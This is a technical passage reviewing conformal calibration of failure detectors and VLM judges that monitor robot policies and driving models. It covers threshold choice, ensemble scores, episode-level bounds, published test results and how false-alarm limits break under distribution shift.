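Conformal calibration needs scores that differ from one case to the next. Suppose a judge gives only a verdict, which the operator records as 1 for "failure" and 0 for "ok". The judge wrongly flags 6 of 40 successful episodes. For a 5% limit, k is 39. The sorted list contains 34 zeros followed by six ones, so the threshold is 1. No verdict is higher than 1, so the calibrated judge never raises an alarm.

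With any limit below about 17%, calibration likewise stops this judge from raising alarms. Above that, the threshold is 0 and the judge behaves exactly as it did before calibration.

Luo and colleagues break ties at random, which would let the system act on some "failure" verdicts instead of all or none. With a 5% limit, it would act on two out of every seven, chosen by chance. That meets the limit, but it discards correct alarms at the same rate as false ones. If the judge originally detected 90% of failures, the system would now stop the robot in only about 26% of them.

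This is a problem for judges like Sentinel's, which end with "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues applied conformal calibration only to STAC, so their bound does not cover the VLM. To calibrate the VLM, an operator would first have to get a score from it. There are several ways to do this:

| Score | What the operator needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the "unsafe" answer token | Access to token probabilities | The first-token version requires an answer before any analysis |
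| Share of prompts that vote "failure" | Several queries per case | Only a few possible values |
| Confidence that the model states in words | One query to any model | Repeated round numbers cause ties |
| Output of a probe on the model's hidden states | Access to the model's internals and extra labelled cases | The probe may not suit new conditions |

Calibration could not make up for a poor score in tests by Marques and colleagues. They found that the probability of a model's "safe" or "unsafe" answer did not reflect everything the model's hidden state contained about safety. So they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally, on the hidden state just before the model answers. Their method flagged at least 95% of safe frames when it used the answer's probability as the score, and about half when it used the probe. Some of that difference arose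 because the version using the answer's probability also flagged more of the unsafe frames.

#### How an ensemble supplies a score

With a hosted model that returns only text, asking several prompts may be the easiest way to get a score. Suppose an operator puts three prompts to the model about each of 40 successful episodes, and each prompt wrongly flags six of them, as the single judge did. The votes might fall like this:

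| "Failure" votes | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |

For a 5% limit, the threshold is the 39th smallest number of votes, which is two, so the judge raises an alarm only when all three prompts vote "failure". For a 15% limit, the threshold is the 35th smallest, which is one, so a majority of two votes is enough to raise an alarm. Raising an alarm on a single vote would require a limit of about 32%. Calibration in effect determines whether the judge uses the "any", "majority" or "all" rule, based on the operator's own episodes and chosen limit.

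Three prompts still give only four possible values, so a 10% limit leads to the same rule as a 5% limit. Fifteen prompts would give 16 values, and averaging token probabilities over even a few prompts would give an almost continuous score. If the prompts share most of their errors, however, when one wrongly flags a successful episode, the others will tend to flag it too. The threshold then has to rise to the top of the scale, and many real failures score below it.

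### Calibrating whole episodes

Any query can stop the robot, so a 5% false-alarm limit on each query can allow false alarms in more than 5% of episodes. One safe but wasteful solution is to divide the limit by the number of queries. With 20 queries per episode, each would get a limit of 0.25%, which would take at least 399 successful episodes to calibrate.

Calibrating on the highest score in each episode requires much less data. The judge raises an alarm during an episode exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the proof needs only one number per episode. Nineteen successes are again enough for a 5% limit, however strongly the scores within an episode depend on each other. The operator must keep the query schedule unchanged, because a judge calibrated with two queries per episode and later used with twenty has more chances to produce a high score and needs a new threshold.

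By contrast, Marques and colleagues calibrate single frames of driving video. Their limit applies to each frame, so an operator could not use it to determine how many drives contain an error.

STAC uses a running total instead of the highest score. At each step, it measures how much the policy's planned actions have changed and adds the result to the total. These measurements are never negative, so the total never falls and its final value is its highest. Agia and colleagues calibrate on the final totals of successful episodes, which bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful episode. A running total can reveal that a robot is slightly more erratic than usual throughout an episode. But it also grows during a slow, successful episode, and a sudden fault early on may not add enough to exceed a threshold based on complete episodes.

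#### Thresholds that change during the episode

Scores often rise or fall predictably as a task proceeds. For example, a VLM judge's suspicion score may rise near the deadline even when nothing is wrong. A constant threshold then has to be high enough to avoid false alarms in the last seconds, which makes it too high earlier in the task.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that varies with time. In its simplest form, the operator computes the average score of successful episodes at each moment, then finds the largest amount by which each calibration episode's score exceeded that average. The conformal formula selects one of these amounts as the margin, and the threshold at each moment is the average plus the margin. The score of a new successful episode stays below this threshold for the whole episode with a probability of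 at least 1 − δ. The proof applies exactly only if the average and the margin come from different episodes. The version that Xu and colleagues use also lets the margin vary with time.

Suppose the scores of successful episodes average 0.1 in the first half and 0.5 near the end, and the selected margin is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.3 early and 0.7 late. An early score of 0.4 triggers an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 0.7. Both thresholds have the same limit on the total false-alarm rate, but the moving one can detect some failures sooner.

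*FailureSpot* (2026), a failure detector that scores each moment of a robot's work, uses a moving threshold. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deliberately keeps its threshold constant. A moving threshold compares the tenth second of a new episode with the tenth second of past ones. If changed conditions slow the robot down, it may be at a different stage of the task. The score of a slow but successful robot could then exceed the threshold simply because the robot is behind schedule.

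## What has conformal calibration achieved in tests on vehicles and robots?

Marques and colleagues tested conformal calibration on VLM judges in a driving simulator. Calibration made the judges miss far fewer dangers but raise far more false alarms. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, it raised the detection rate from 4.6% to 89.6% and the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 51.8%. False alarms increased because the researchers had set a limit on missed dangers, and meeting it required a threshold low enough to flag many safe cases.

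### Judging a planned path

In the CARLA simulator, a driving model called SimLingo planned the car's path. For each plan, the VLM received one front-camera image with the path drawn on it and a fixed prompt to assess whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if the car hit a vehicle, a pedestrian or another object when it followed the path for 2.5 seconds without replanning.

The researchers collected 40,455 frames from 90 drives, in 30 scenarios that involved hard braking, pedestrians on the road or a wall. They kept all the drives from each scenario together, so the 15,321 test frames came from scenarios absent from the calibration data. Of the test frames, 2,489 (16%) were unsafe. The two judges, Qwen3-VL and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, each have about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned neither. The limit on missed dangers was 10%.

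The method has four parts:

1. **Probe.** A small classifier estimates, from the VLM's hidden state, the probability that the path is unsafe. The researchers fitted it to 19,528 labelled frames. A frame's score for a label is one minus the probability that the probe gives that label.
2. **Projection.** A technique called UMAP reduces each hidden state to a point on a plane, keeping similar states close together.
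3. **Local quantiles.** For a new frame, each past unsafe frame gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/h), where d is its distance on the plane and h controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The local quantile is the score at or below which 90% of that weight lies. Past safe frames give a second local quantile for the "safe" label.
4. **Correction for each label.** The local quantiles carry no guarantee, so the researchers used another 5,606 labelled frames, including 856 unsafe ones. They measured how far each unsafe frame's score lay above or below its local quantile and took the 772nd smallest of these differences, as the conformal formula requires for a 10% limit. They repeated this for safe frames.

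The threshold for the "unsafe" label is then

threshold at a frame = local quantile at that frame + correction

Suppose the correction is 0.05. In scenes where the probe usually detects danger, the local quantile might be 0.40, which gives a threshold of 0.45. The method then raises an alarm only if the probe estimates the chance of danger at 55% or more. In scenes where the probe often misses danger, the local quantile might be 0.80, which gives a threshold of 0.85, so an estimate of 15% is enough. The method therefore raises alarms most readily in the kinds of scene where the probe is least reliable at detecting danger.

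### Why the false alarms increased

The table compares the full method with the uncalibrated judges and with versions that each lack one part. The "10% rule" raises an alarm unless the VLM assigns "safe" a probability above 90%, which would be sensible if the VLM's probabilities were accurate.

| Rule | Qwen: false-alarm rate | Qwen: detection rate | Cosmos: false-alarm rate | Cosmos: detection rate |
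|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's own verdict | 0.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 39.1% |
| 10% rule, uncalibrated | 2.1% | 20.1% | 37.3% | 78.1% |
| Full method | 51.8% | 89.6% | 44.5% | 88.4% |
| Without the probe | 95.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Without local quantiles | 27.7% | 77.5% | 30.4% | 80.5% |
| Without the projection | 41.6% | 84.3% | 37.9% | 82.4% |
| Same correction for both labels | 15.4% | 70.9% | 11.9% | 66.7% |

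A monitor can detect nine in ten unsafe frames only if it also flags the ones that look almost harmless. The probe rates many safe frames as equally suspicious, so it flags them too.

The calibrated Qwen judge raised about 8,900 alarms on the test frames, and 25% of them were correct. For the calibrated Cosmos judge, 28% were correct. Without calibration, the Qwen judge raised only about 150 alarms. About three quarters of those were correct, but it missed about 2,370 of the 2,489 unsafe frames.

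Unsafe frames would be much rarer in ordinary driving than in the test. If 2% of frames were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 4% of either calibrated judge's alarms would be correct. In the test, about 65% of the alarms came from frames where the method could not rule out either label.

The calibrated judges missed 10.4% and 11.6% of unsafe frames, slightly more than the 10% limit. Marques and colleagues note that both results are within the range that chance would produce if the frames were exchangeable. But neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 15,321 frames from a few dozen drives carry much less information than the same number of independent frames. The researchers also found that the results were sensitive to the settings of the projection and the weights. Another set of drives could give a miss rate noticeably further from 10%.

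### Improving the score or moving the threshold

With a fixed score, lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate can fall. If one rule has both a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another on the same cases, the two rules must rank the cases differently.

In the Cosmos results, the 10% rule, which uses the VLM's own probabilities, detected 78.1% of unsafe frames with a 37.3% false-alarm rate. The version without local quantiles, which applies one threshold to the probe's output, detected 80.5% with a 30.4% false-alarm rate. On these test frames, that means about 60 more detections and about 890 fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold on the VLM's own probability could not produce this improvement, because it cannot raise the detection rate while lowering the false-alarm rate. The probe's score must therefore separate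 safe from unsafe frames better, at least in this range.

The improvement required 19,528 labelled frames, which the uncalibrated judge did not need. It therefore reflects both training a better score on labelled data and having access to the model's hidden states. Qwen's results don't allow as clear a comparison, because its 10% rule raised so few alarms that it is hard to compare with the others.

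Using the same correction for both labels gave much lower false-alarm rates with the same probe. About 85% of the frames used for the correction were safe, so they largely determined the shared correction, which was too strict to catch many of the unsafe frames. For Qwen, switching from this version to the full method added about 470 detections and 4,700 false alarms, or about ten false alarms for each additional danger detected. For Cosmos, the ratio was about eight to one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a collision.

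The contribution of the local quantiles is less clear. Without them, the judges missed 22.5% and 19.5% of unsafe frames, about twice the limit, probably because the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. Adding local quantiles brought the miss rates close to 10% but also increased false alarms.

Some of that gain could come from flagging more frames. If the version without local quantiles had also flagged a random third of the frames it passed, Qwen's detection rate would have been about 85%, with the same 52% false-alarm rate as the full method. The full method did better, detecting 89.6%. But a lower single threshold would also beat random flagging, and Marques and colleagues do not report how it would compare with the full method, so the local quantiles may have worked mainly by lowering the threshold.

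An operator who cared most about avoiding false alarms could calibrate the same probe on safe frames instead. The paper reports no results for this, but the shared-correction results give some indication. With Cosmos, that version detected two thirds of the unsafe frames with a 12% false-alarm rate, which would still be too high for a judge that checks frame after frame of ordinary driving.

### Detectors that read the robot's policy

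Researchers have also applied conformal thresholds to detectors that read signals from a robot's policy rather than using a VLM as the judge. The results show how a calibrated threshold performs with other scores, which may be better or worse than a VLM's. Many of the policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built on VLMs but output robot movements.

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful demonstrations. Its best-performing score uses a neural network trained to transform the policy's observations (camera features and the robot's joint and gripper positions) into random noise with a known distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to land farther from the centre of that distribution than familiar ones, and the score is the squared distance from the centre. Because this score measures unfamiliarity, FAIL-Detect can raise false alarms when a robot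 succeeds in an unusual way.

*SAFE* (2025) uses failures as well as successes. Its score comes from a small network that reads the last layer of a VLA policy and learns to predict whether the episode will fail. One version adds up its predictions over time, and another uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. The researchers trained a single detector on several tasks and tested it on tasks it had not seen.

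During training, SAFE treats every moment of a failed episode as a failure, even if the robot worked well until it dropped the object. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to avoid this by comparing the highest-scoring moments of failed and successful episodes. For each pair, the training penalty is

max(0, m − highest score in the failed episode + highest score in the successful episode)

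The penalty falls to zero once the failed episode's peak score exceeds the successful one's by a margin m. This affects false alarms because, with a constant threshold, a successful episode triggers one exactly when its peak exceeds the threshold. A second penalty helps keep scores in a failed episode high after their sharpest rise.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's type of score but change the data. They rerun the policy with added clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions, and use these episodes both to train the detector and to set its threshold. This is meant to make the calibration data more like the conditions the robot will meet later.

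### Did the detectors keep to their false-alarm limits?

All four systems set a moving threshold from successful episodes, which limits false alarms per episode as long as conditions stay the same.

SAFE provides the clearest check, because it plots the true negative rate against the limit for five combinations of policy and test environment. The researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones. In the LIBERO simulations, each split left about 140 episodes for calibration. Based on the policies' average success rates, roughly 75 to 120 of those would have been successes. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to the limit in two of the five combinations and above it in the other three, including the one with a real robot. The paper attributes the excess to differences between the calibration tasks and the new ones.

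Park and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. Their main results give only balanced accuracy, which combines false alarms and missed detections, so they do not show whether the detectors met the limits. The table compares their detector with the version of SAFE that adds up its predictions.

| Policy and test environment | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
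|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 82.3% | 77.5% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| π0, LIBERO simulation | 87.0% | 80.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 78.8% | 64.1% | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 99.2% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real robot in a toy kitchen or similar set | 78.4% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

Hide-and-Seek had the higher balanced accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, including all five on new tasks. Both detectors used the same type of threshold and the same false-alarm limits, so the gain comes from a better score. On new LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, a balanced accuracy of 83.4% means the detection rate was 66.8 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate was 20%, the average of the three limits, the detector caught about 87% of failures. A detector that meets a 20% limit may still interrupt one in five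 successful episodes, which is too many for a robot that rarely fails.

Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged over nine limits, from 10% to 90%. Few operators would accept the higher ones, since a 90% limit lets the detector flag nine successful episodes in ten. Their main measure, F1, combines precision P and detection rate D as 2PD / (P + D):

| Policy | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
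|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE in all four settings, but on the real robot with π0, flagging every episode scored higher than either. Flagging everything gives a high F1 when failures are common, and its score here implies that about 58% of the episodes failed. F1 also doesn't count successful episodes that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so it is a poor measure of how often a competent robot would be interrupted.

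SAFECAST also raised the area under a curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate from 0.26 to 0.38 on the real robot with π0. This measure differs from the usual AUROC. Always predicting failure scores zero on it but 0.5 on AUROC, so scores below 0.5 do not mean that the detectors were worse than chance. A detector could also score higher on this measure without ranking episodes any better, if its nine thresholds covered a wider range of false-alarm rates.

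The thresholds for the real-robot tests came from 14 successes in ordinary conditions and 9 in altered conditions for π0, and from 19 and 12 for π0-FAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding episodes from altered conditions does not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change.

Xu and colleagues had 97 to 989 successful episodes per task for calibration in simulation, but only 14 to 30 on real robots. They had only ten episodes for setting the margin above the average score in a test where two robot arms cleaned up a spill. As in Sentinel's real-robot test, that is too few to set a false-alarm limit below 9.1%.

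FAIL-Detect's best balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages use the best of several scores in each test, so an operator who had to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. At 75% balanced accuracy, a detector that catches 80% of failures has a 30% false-alarm rate. When the researchers changed the starting conditions on the real robots, such as by crumpling a towel the robot had to fold, some detectors calibrated in familiar conditions flagged every episode.

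Xu and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, which can be high even when a detector raises many false alarms. As printed, its formula multiplies the detection rate by the share of episodes that succeed, and the true negative rate by the share that fail. On a simulated task in which a robot placed a square nut on a peg, 90% of episodes succeeded, so a detector that flagged every episode would score 0.90. The measure therefore gives false alarms less weight the more often the robot succeeds.

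### How early the alarms came

Park and colleagues varied the false-alarm limit and found that looser limits gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. A stricter limit raises the threshold, so a score that grows during an episode takes longer to cross it. The language model GPT-5.2 judged from the videos when failure began, and their detector raised alarms close to those times.

The shape of the threshold also affects how early and how accurately a detector raises alarms. On the nut-and-peg task, STAC, the detector from Sentinel that adds up changes in the robot's planned actions, took an average of 352 steps to raise an alarm with its original constant threshold. That is more than twice the average length of a successful episode, 151 steps. When Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold with a moving one, the average time to an alarm fell to 119 steps and STAC's weighted accuracy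 rose from 0.38 to 0.76. But on two of the eight combinations of task and conditions, the moving threshold reduced weighted accuracy, from 0.72 to 0.46 and from 0.26 to 0.05.

With a 15% false-alarm limit, *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures of one policy, π0-FAST, after the first timestep in LIBERO. The robot had barely moved, so the detector may have been responding to a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake. Such early alarms could let an operator intervene before any harm was done, but the detector could also raise false alarms when the robot succeeds at a task it usually fails. In the tests on new tasks, π0-FAST in LIBERO was one of the three combinations of policy and simulator in which false alarms exceeded the limit.

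### Comparison with a VLM judge

Of these four studies, only Park and colleagues' reports a direct comparison with a VLM judge. Xu and colleagues compared FAIL-Detect with STAC but left out Sentinel's VLM to keep the system fast. The SAFE paper also leaves out VLM judges, for a similar reason. Rajaprakash and colleagues compared SAFECAST with SAFE.

Park and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge the OpenVLA policy on the LIBERO tasks. At each step, the model received the frames so far and answered whether the robot was succeeding or failing. A single "failure" answer flagged the episode.

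| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.2% | 2.343 seconds |
| Hide-and-Seek | 84.3% | 0.001 seconds |

If both detectors caught 90% of failures, these accuracies would imply false-alarm rates of about 48% for the VLM and 21% for Hide-and-Seek. The researchers suggest that the policy's internal signals may contain information that the camera images lack.

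The comparison also favoured Hide-and-Seek for reasons unrelated to the two sources of information. Park and colleagues trained their detector on successful and failed episodes from the same policy and calibrated its threshold, while the VLM was neither trained nor calibrated. A judge also has many chances to raise a false alarm when one "failure" answer decides the whole episode. A fairer test would read a probability from the VLM at each step and calibrate it on the same successful episodes with the same limit per episode. Any remaining difference in detection would then come from the scores.

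## Does the false-alarm limit hold when conditions change?

A conformal limit on false alarms assumes that the next successful episode is exchangeable with those in the calibration set. This assumption can fail in several ways after the robot is deployed, some of them unrelated to the camera images.

### How exchangeability fails in use

New lighting, objects or camera positions can raise the scores of successful episodes, causing more false alarms than the limit allows. They can also lower the scores, which makes false alarms rarer but may cause the judge to miss more failures.

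Updating the policy can have the same effect. Agia and colleagues found something similar when they calibrated STAC, Sentinel's detector for erratic behaviour, on the demonstrations used to train the policy. This would have saved them from collecting separate successful episodes, but it significantly increased false alarms (they give no figure). They explain that a learned policy's small errors lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors. Its successful episodes therefore look more erratic than the demonstrations.

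A company that hosts a VLM may also replace the model, leaving the operator with a threshold set for a different model's scores. On the box-closing videos, GPT-4o flagged 9% of successes, while Gemini flagged 45%. Changing the prompt can have as large an effect. Weng and colleagues cite a test by Hu in which paraphrasing a moderation policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

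A changed model or prompt is the easiest problem to fix, because the judge only watches the robot. An operator can rescore saved recordings of past successes with the new model or prompt, then set a new threshold without running the robot again. Rescoring a few recordings every day would also help detect changes the model's host had not announced.

Fine-tuning the judge on the same episodes used to calibrate it can also break the false-alarm limit. *Conformal Prediction for Zero Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) shows that adapting a VLM to its calibration examples breaks exchangeability, so its error rate on new images misses the target. An operator with few successful episodes might use them for both purposes, which would probably make the threshold too low.

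#### Choosing the successes by hand

Agia and colleagues removed successful episodes with unacceptable behaviour, such as jittery movement, from their simulated calibration sets so that the detectors would remain sensitive to such behaviour. But they labelled test episodes only by whether the robot completed the task, so an alarm on a jittery success still counted as a false alarm.

If the operator removes a share r of successes before calibrating, and the detector would flag all of them, the average false-alarm rate over all successes can be as high as

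r + (1 − r)δ

If inspection removes 10% of successes from the calibration data, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit could flag up to 14.5% of all successes, because it might flag every success of the kind removed and 5% of the rest. The limit still applies to successes that would have passed the same inspection. If that is all the operator wants, the operator should inspect the test episodes the same way before counting false alarms.

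#### Counting frames as separate cases

Suppose an operator has ten successful episodes of 200 frames each, and the judge's score barely changes within an episode. If the operator treats the 2,000 frames as separate cases, the conformal formula for a 5% false-alarm limit sets the threshold at the 1,901st smallest score. That score comes from the highest-scoring of the ten episodes, so a new successful episode has a 1 in 11 chance (9.1%) of exceeding it and causing a false alarm. Ten episodes are too few for a 5% limit, even though 2,000 frames make it look possible.

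When scores do vary within an episode, each frame is another chance for an alarm. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple probe to detect approaching failure from a robot policy's internal activations. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores from episodes with unaltered camera images. On those same episodes, the probe still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images in their main test. But the example shows that a 5% limit per step can allow several warnings per episode even when conditions have not changed.

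### Moving a threshold to a second benchmark

Weng and colleagues applied their UnsafeBench thresholds unchanged to HoliSafe-Bench. The table shows the averages over the seven VLMs. The rows for 1% and 10% were calculated from the published results for each model.

| False-alarm limit set on UnsafeBench | Mean of 15 prompts: false-alarm rate | Mean of 15 prompts: detection rate | Prompt chosen for the limit: false-alarm rate | Prompt chosen for the limit: detection rate |
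|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3% | 17.3% | 5.3% | 19.6% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 40.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| 10% | 26.7% | 53.5% | 27.0% | 52.2% |

With a 5% limit, the prompt with the lowest NLL also had a false-alarm rate of 17.4%. Calibrating the probabilities did not help. The rate was 19.5% for the calibrated single prompt and 17.4% for the calibrated mean.

Weng and colleagues set the thresholds on about 4,800 safe images, so a small sample can't explain these results. With that many images, an ordinary percentile and the conformal formula give almost the same threshold. On new UnsafeBench images, the false-alarm rates stayed between 5.1% and 6.0%.

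The averaged score also detected a larger share of unsafe cases on the second benchmark (40.7%) than on the first (29.7%), so the models seem to have given higher scores to both safe and unsafe cases. If 2% of cases were unsafe, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct, compared with about 9% at the rates measured on UnsafeBench.

False-alarm rates for individual models also varied widely around the averages. They ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% for the mean of 15 prompts and from 0.4% to 52.1% for the prompt with the lowest NLL. A low false-alarm rate sometimes came with poor detection. With the prompt chosen for the 5% limit, MiniCPM-V raised false alarms on only 1.4% of safe cases, but its detection rate fell from 25.7% on the first benchmark to 7.9% on the second.

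Going from images alone to images with queries is a bigger change than moving a robot to another room. The test shows that a limit can fail badly, but not how much a particular robot's false-alarm rate would change.

### When a detector reacts to the scene instead of the failure

Sentinel's box-closing test involved a more ordinary change, in the size of the boxes. Agia and colleagues set each detector's threshold on successes with familiar boxes, then measured how often it correctly stayed silent during new successes:

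| What the detector measures | True negative rate, familiar boxes | True negative rate, rescaled boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity, using CLIP | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Image similarity, using ResNet | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Similarity of 3D observations, using the policy's encoder | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Consistency of planned actions, using STAC | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The similarity detectors measure how far each observation is from those in the calibration set and add up the distances. They flagged every episode with a rescaled box, whether it succeeded or failed. In the failed episodes, the detector that used the policy's encoder raised its alarm an average of 1.6 seconds into the 24-second episode, so it was probably reacting to the box rather than to a mistake.

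STAC may have raised so few false alarms because the policy's plans can remain consistent if it copes with the new box. Two other versions of STAC also held up fairly well, with true negative rates changing from 0.90 to 0.85 and from 0.95 to 0.97. The conformal bound did not guarantee these results because it does not cover successes in changed conditions, as Agia and colleagues point out. A different change might make the policy's plans erratic even when it succeeds.

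An operator who saw only the combined results could easily miss the problem. The two image detectors had a true negative rate of 0.68 and an accuracy of 79% over familiar and rescaled boxes together.

### Can the average be acceptable while some cases fail?

False-alarm rates can differ between tasks, just as they can between day and night. If the robot succeeds equally often at ten tasks, a false-alarm rate that averages 5% overall could be 41% on one task and 1% on each of the other nine.

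*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) measured this kind of imbalance in image classification. The study tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches each text label in a list. Conformal calibration turned these scores into a set of plausible labels for each image. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the correct label, and it should be at least 90%.

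The researchers calibrated each model on 25,000 photographs from 1,000 classes and then tested it on sketches of the same classes. Average coverage, the share of sketches for which the model's set of labels included the correct one, fell only to about 86%. But for 10–12% of classes, coverage was below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance with 50 sketches per class if the true coverage were 90%. Coverage for the worst class was zero.

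The models covered a class poorly when they were bad at recognising sketches of it. How well they had recognised photographs of the class barely predicted its coverage. No measure that Sharma and Dutta computed from the photographs had a correlation above 0.19 with coverage of the sketches. Larger models were more accurate, but still left 10–13% of classes below 70%.

These models chose between object names and did not judge agents, but a false-alarm limit for a runtime judge could fail just as unevenly. An operator might not be able to tell from calibration data which tasks would exceed the limit.

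### Stopped episodes hide false alarms

If every alarm stops the robot, recalibrating on successful episodes collected after conditions change will miss the episodes that the judge flagged but that would have succeeded. Those episodes never finish, so they don't enter the new calibration set.

Suppose the first threshold is set correctly and flags 5% of successes. If the operator then recalibrates on the successes that finished, the new threshold cuts off the top 5% of the remaining 95%. The true false-alarm rate after m recalibrations is approximately

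1 − 0.95^(m+1)

The false-alarm rate rises to 9.75% after one recalibration and 26% after five, even if nothing else changes. Each new threshold still appears to flag only 5% of the successes on record.

Using the judge's own verdicts in place of the missing labels would not solve the problem. Sharma and Dutta tried something similar when they labeled the sketches with the models' guesses and then set a threshold for each class. Average coverage fell to 61–71%, and 36–57% of classes had coverage below 70%. The guesses were wrong most often for the classes that most needed a new threshold.

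### Ways to restore the limit

#### Weighting past episodes

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble those the system now faces. The weight is the ratio of how common a kind of case is now to how common it was during calibration. The threshold is the smallest score for which

total weight of calibration scores at or below it ≥ (1 − δ) × (total calibration weight + weight of the new case)

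If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose an operator calibrates on 80 successes by day and 20 at night, but half of the robot's successes now happen at night. If the old threshold flags 1% of day successes and 21% of night successes, its average false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 11%. To correct for the change, each day episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each night episode gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted threshold is higher, to bring the average back to the limit. The unequal weights also make the 100 episodes only about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

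Weighting requires calibration episodes from every kind of condition. If none were recorded at night, for example, weighting the other episodes differently can't make up for that. Weighting also assumes that successful night episodes still get the same scores as before, which may not be true after the policy or model changes.

The operator can estimate the weights without knowing the outcome of every new episode, but stopped episodes can still bias the estimate. The weights should reflect the share of successful episodes that happen at night. If the robot fails more often at night, counting all episodes will overstate that share. Counting only finished successes will understate it if the judge raises more false alarms at night, because those alarms stop episodes that would have succeeded.

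#### Adjusting the threshold continuously

Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the error level as results come in. A simple variant adjusts the threshold directly. The threshold falls by γδ after each success without an alarm and rises by γ(1 − δ) after each false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm limit and γ is a chosen step size. With a 5% limit, it takes 19 successes without an alarm to offset the rise from one false alarm.

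Adding up all the changes over T successful episodes gives

average false-alarm rate = δ + (final threshold − initial threshold) / (γT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move by much more than 1 in total. With γ = 0.05, the average false-alarm rate over 1,000 successes therefore stays within about 2 percentage points of the limit, however conditions change. This bound applies only to the long-run average, so many of the false alarms could still come in a single week.

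The method depends on knowing which alarms were false. If every alarm stops the robot and the operator updates the threshold only after episodes that finish successfully, the threshold can only fall, until the judge flags every episode. If the operator instead counts every alarm as false, the method limits the total number of alarms, so when the robot starts to fail more often, the threshold rises and the judge misses more of the failures.

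#### Setting separate thresholds

With separate thresholds for day and night, the limit holds even if the robot starts working more at night, as long as the operator knows which group each episode belongs to. But new successes still have to resemble the old ones within each group.

When Sharma and Dutta set a separate threshold for each class, the worst class's coverage rose from about 20% to 52–55% on new photographs but stayed at zero on sketches. This was because the thresholds learned from photographs had little relation to those needed for sketches. Another method, Conf-OT, used unlabelled sketches to adjust the scores. It brought average coverage back to 89–90%, but the worst class's coverage was still zero.

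#### Labelling new cases

Setting a separate threshold for each class from labelled sketches raised CLIP's coverage of the worst class to 75%, the largest improvement in the study but still below the target. It also increased the average set size from 27 to 39 labels, making the sets less useful. With 15 labelled sketches per class (15,000 in total), coverage of the worst class reached only about 53%. With five or fewer per class, every threshold was infinite, because a 10% limit needs at least nine cases per class.

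A robot operator would have far fewer groups to label. The operator could run the judge in the new conditions for a while without letting it stop the robot, so that every episode has a known outcome. This is practical only if failures are harmless or a person is watching. A separate 5% limit for each of four tasks would require at least 76 successful episodes in total.

New labels can be used to correct the threshold, but they can't fix a score that has become less informative. Mahato and Ren trained their probe on episodes with part of the camera image blocked. Within failed episodes, its AUROC for picking out the moments shortly before failure was 0.97 with the same blocking, but 0.69 when they shifted the image instead. The 0.97 is probably optimistic because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. After a drop like this, resetting the threshold to keep false alarms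 at 5% will probably cause many more missed failures.

### Auditing the realised false-alarm rate

An operator can learn how many alarms are false by letting some flagged episodes continue. A person or a fixed rule first excludes alarms where continuing could cause harm. A program then picks a random share of the rest, and in those episodes the robot carries on as if the judge had raised no alarm.

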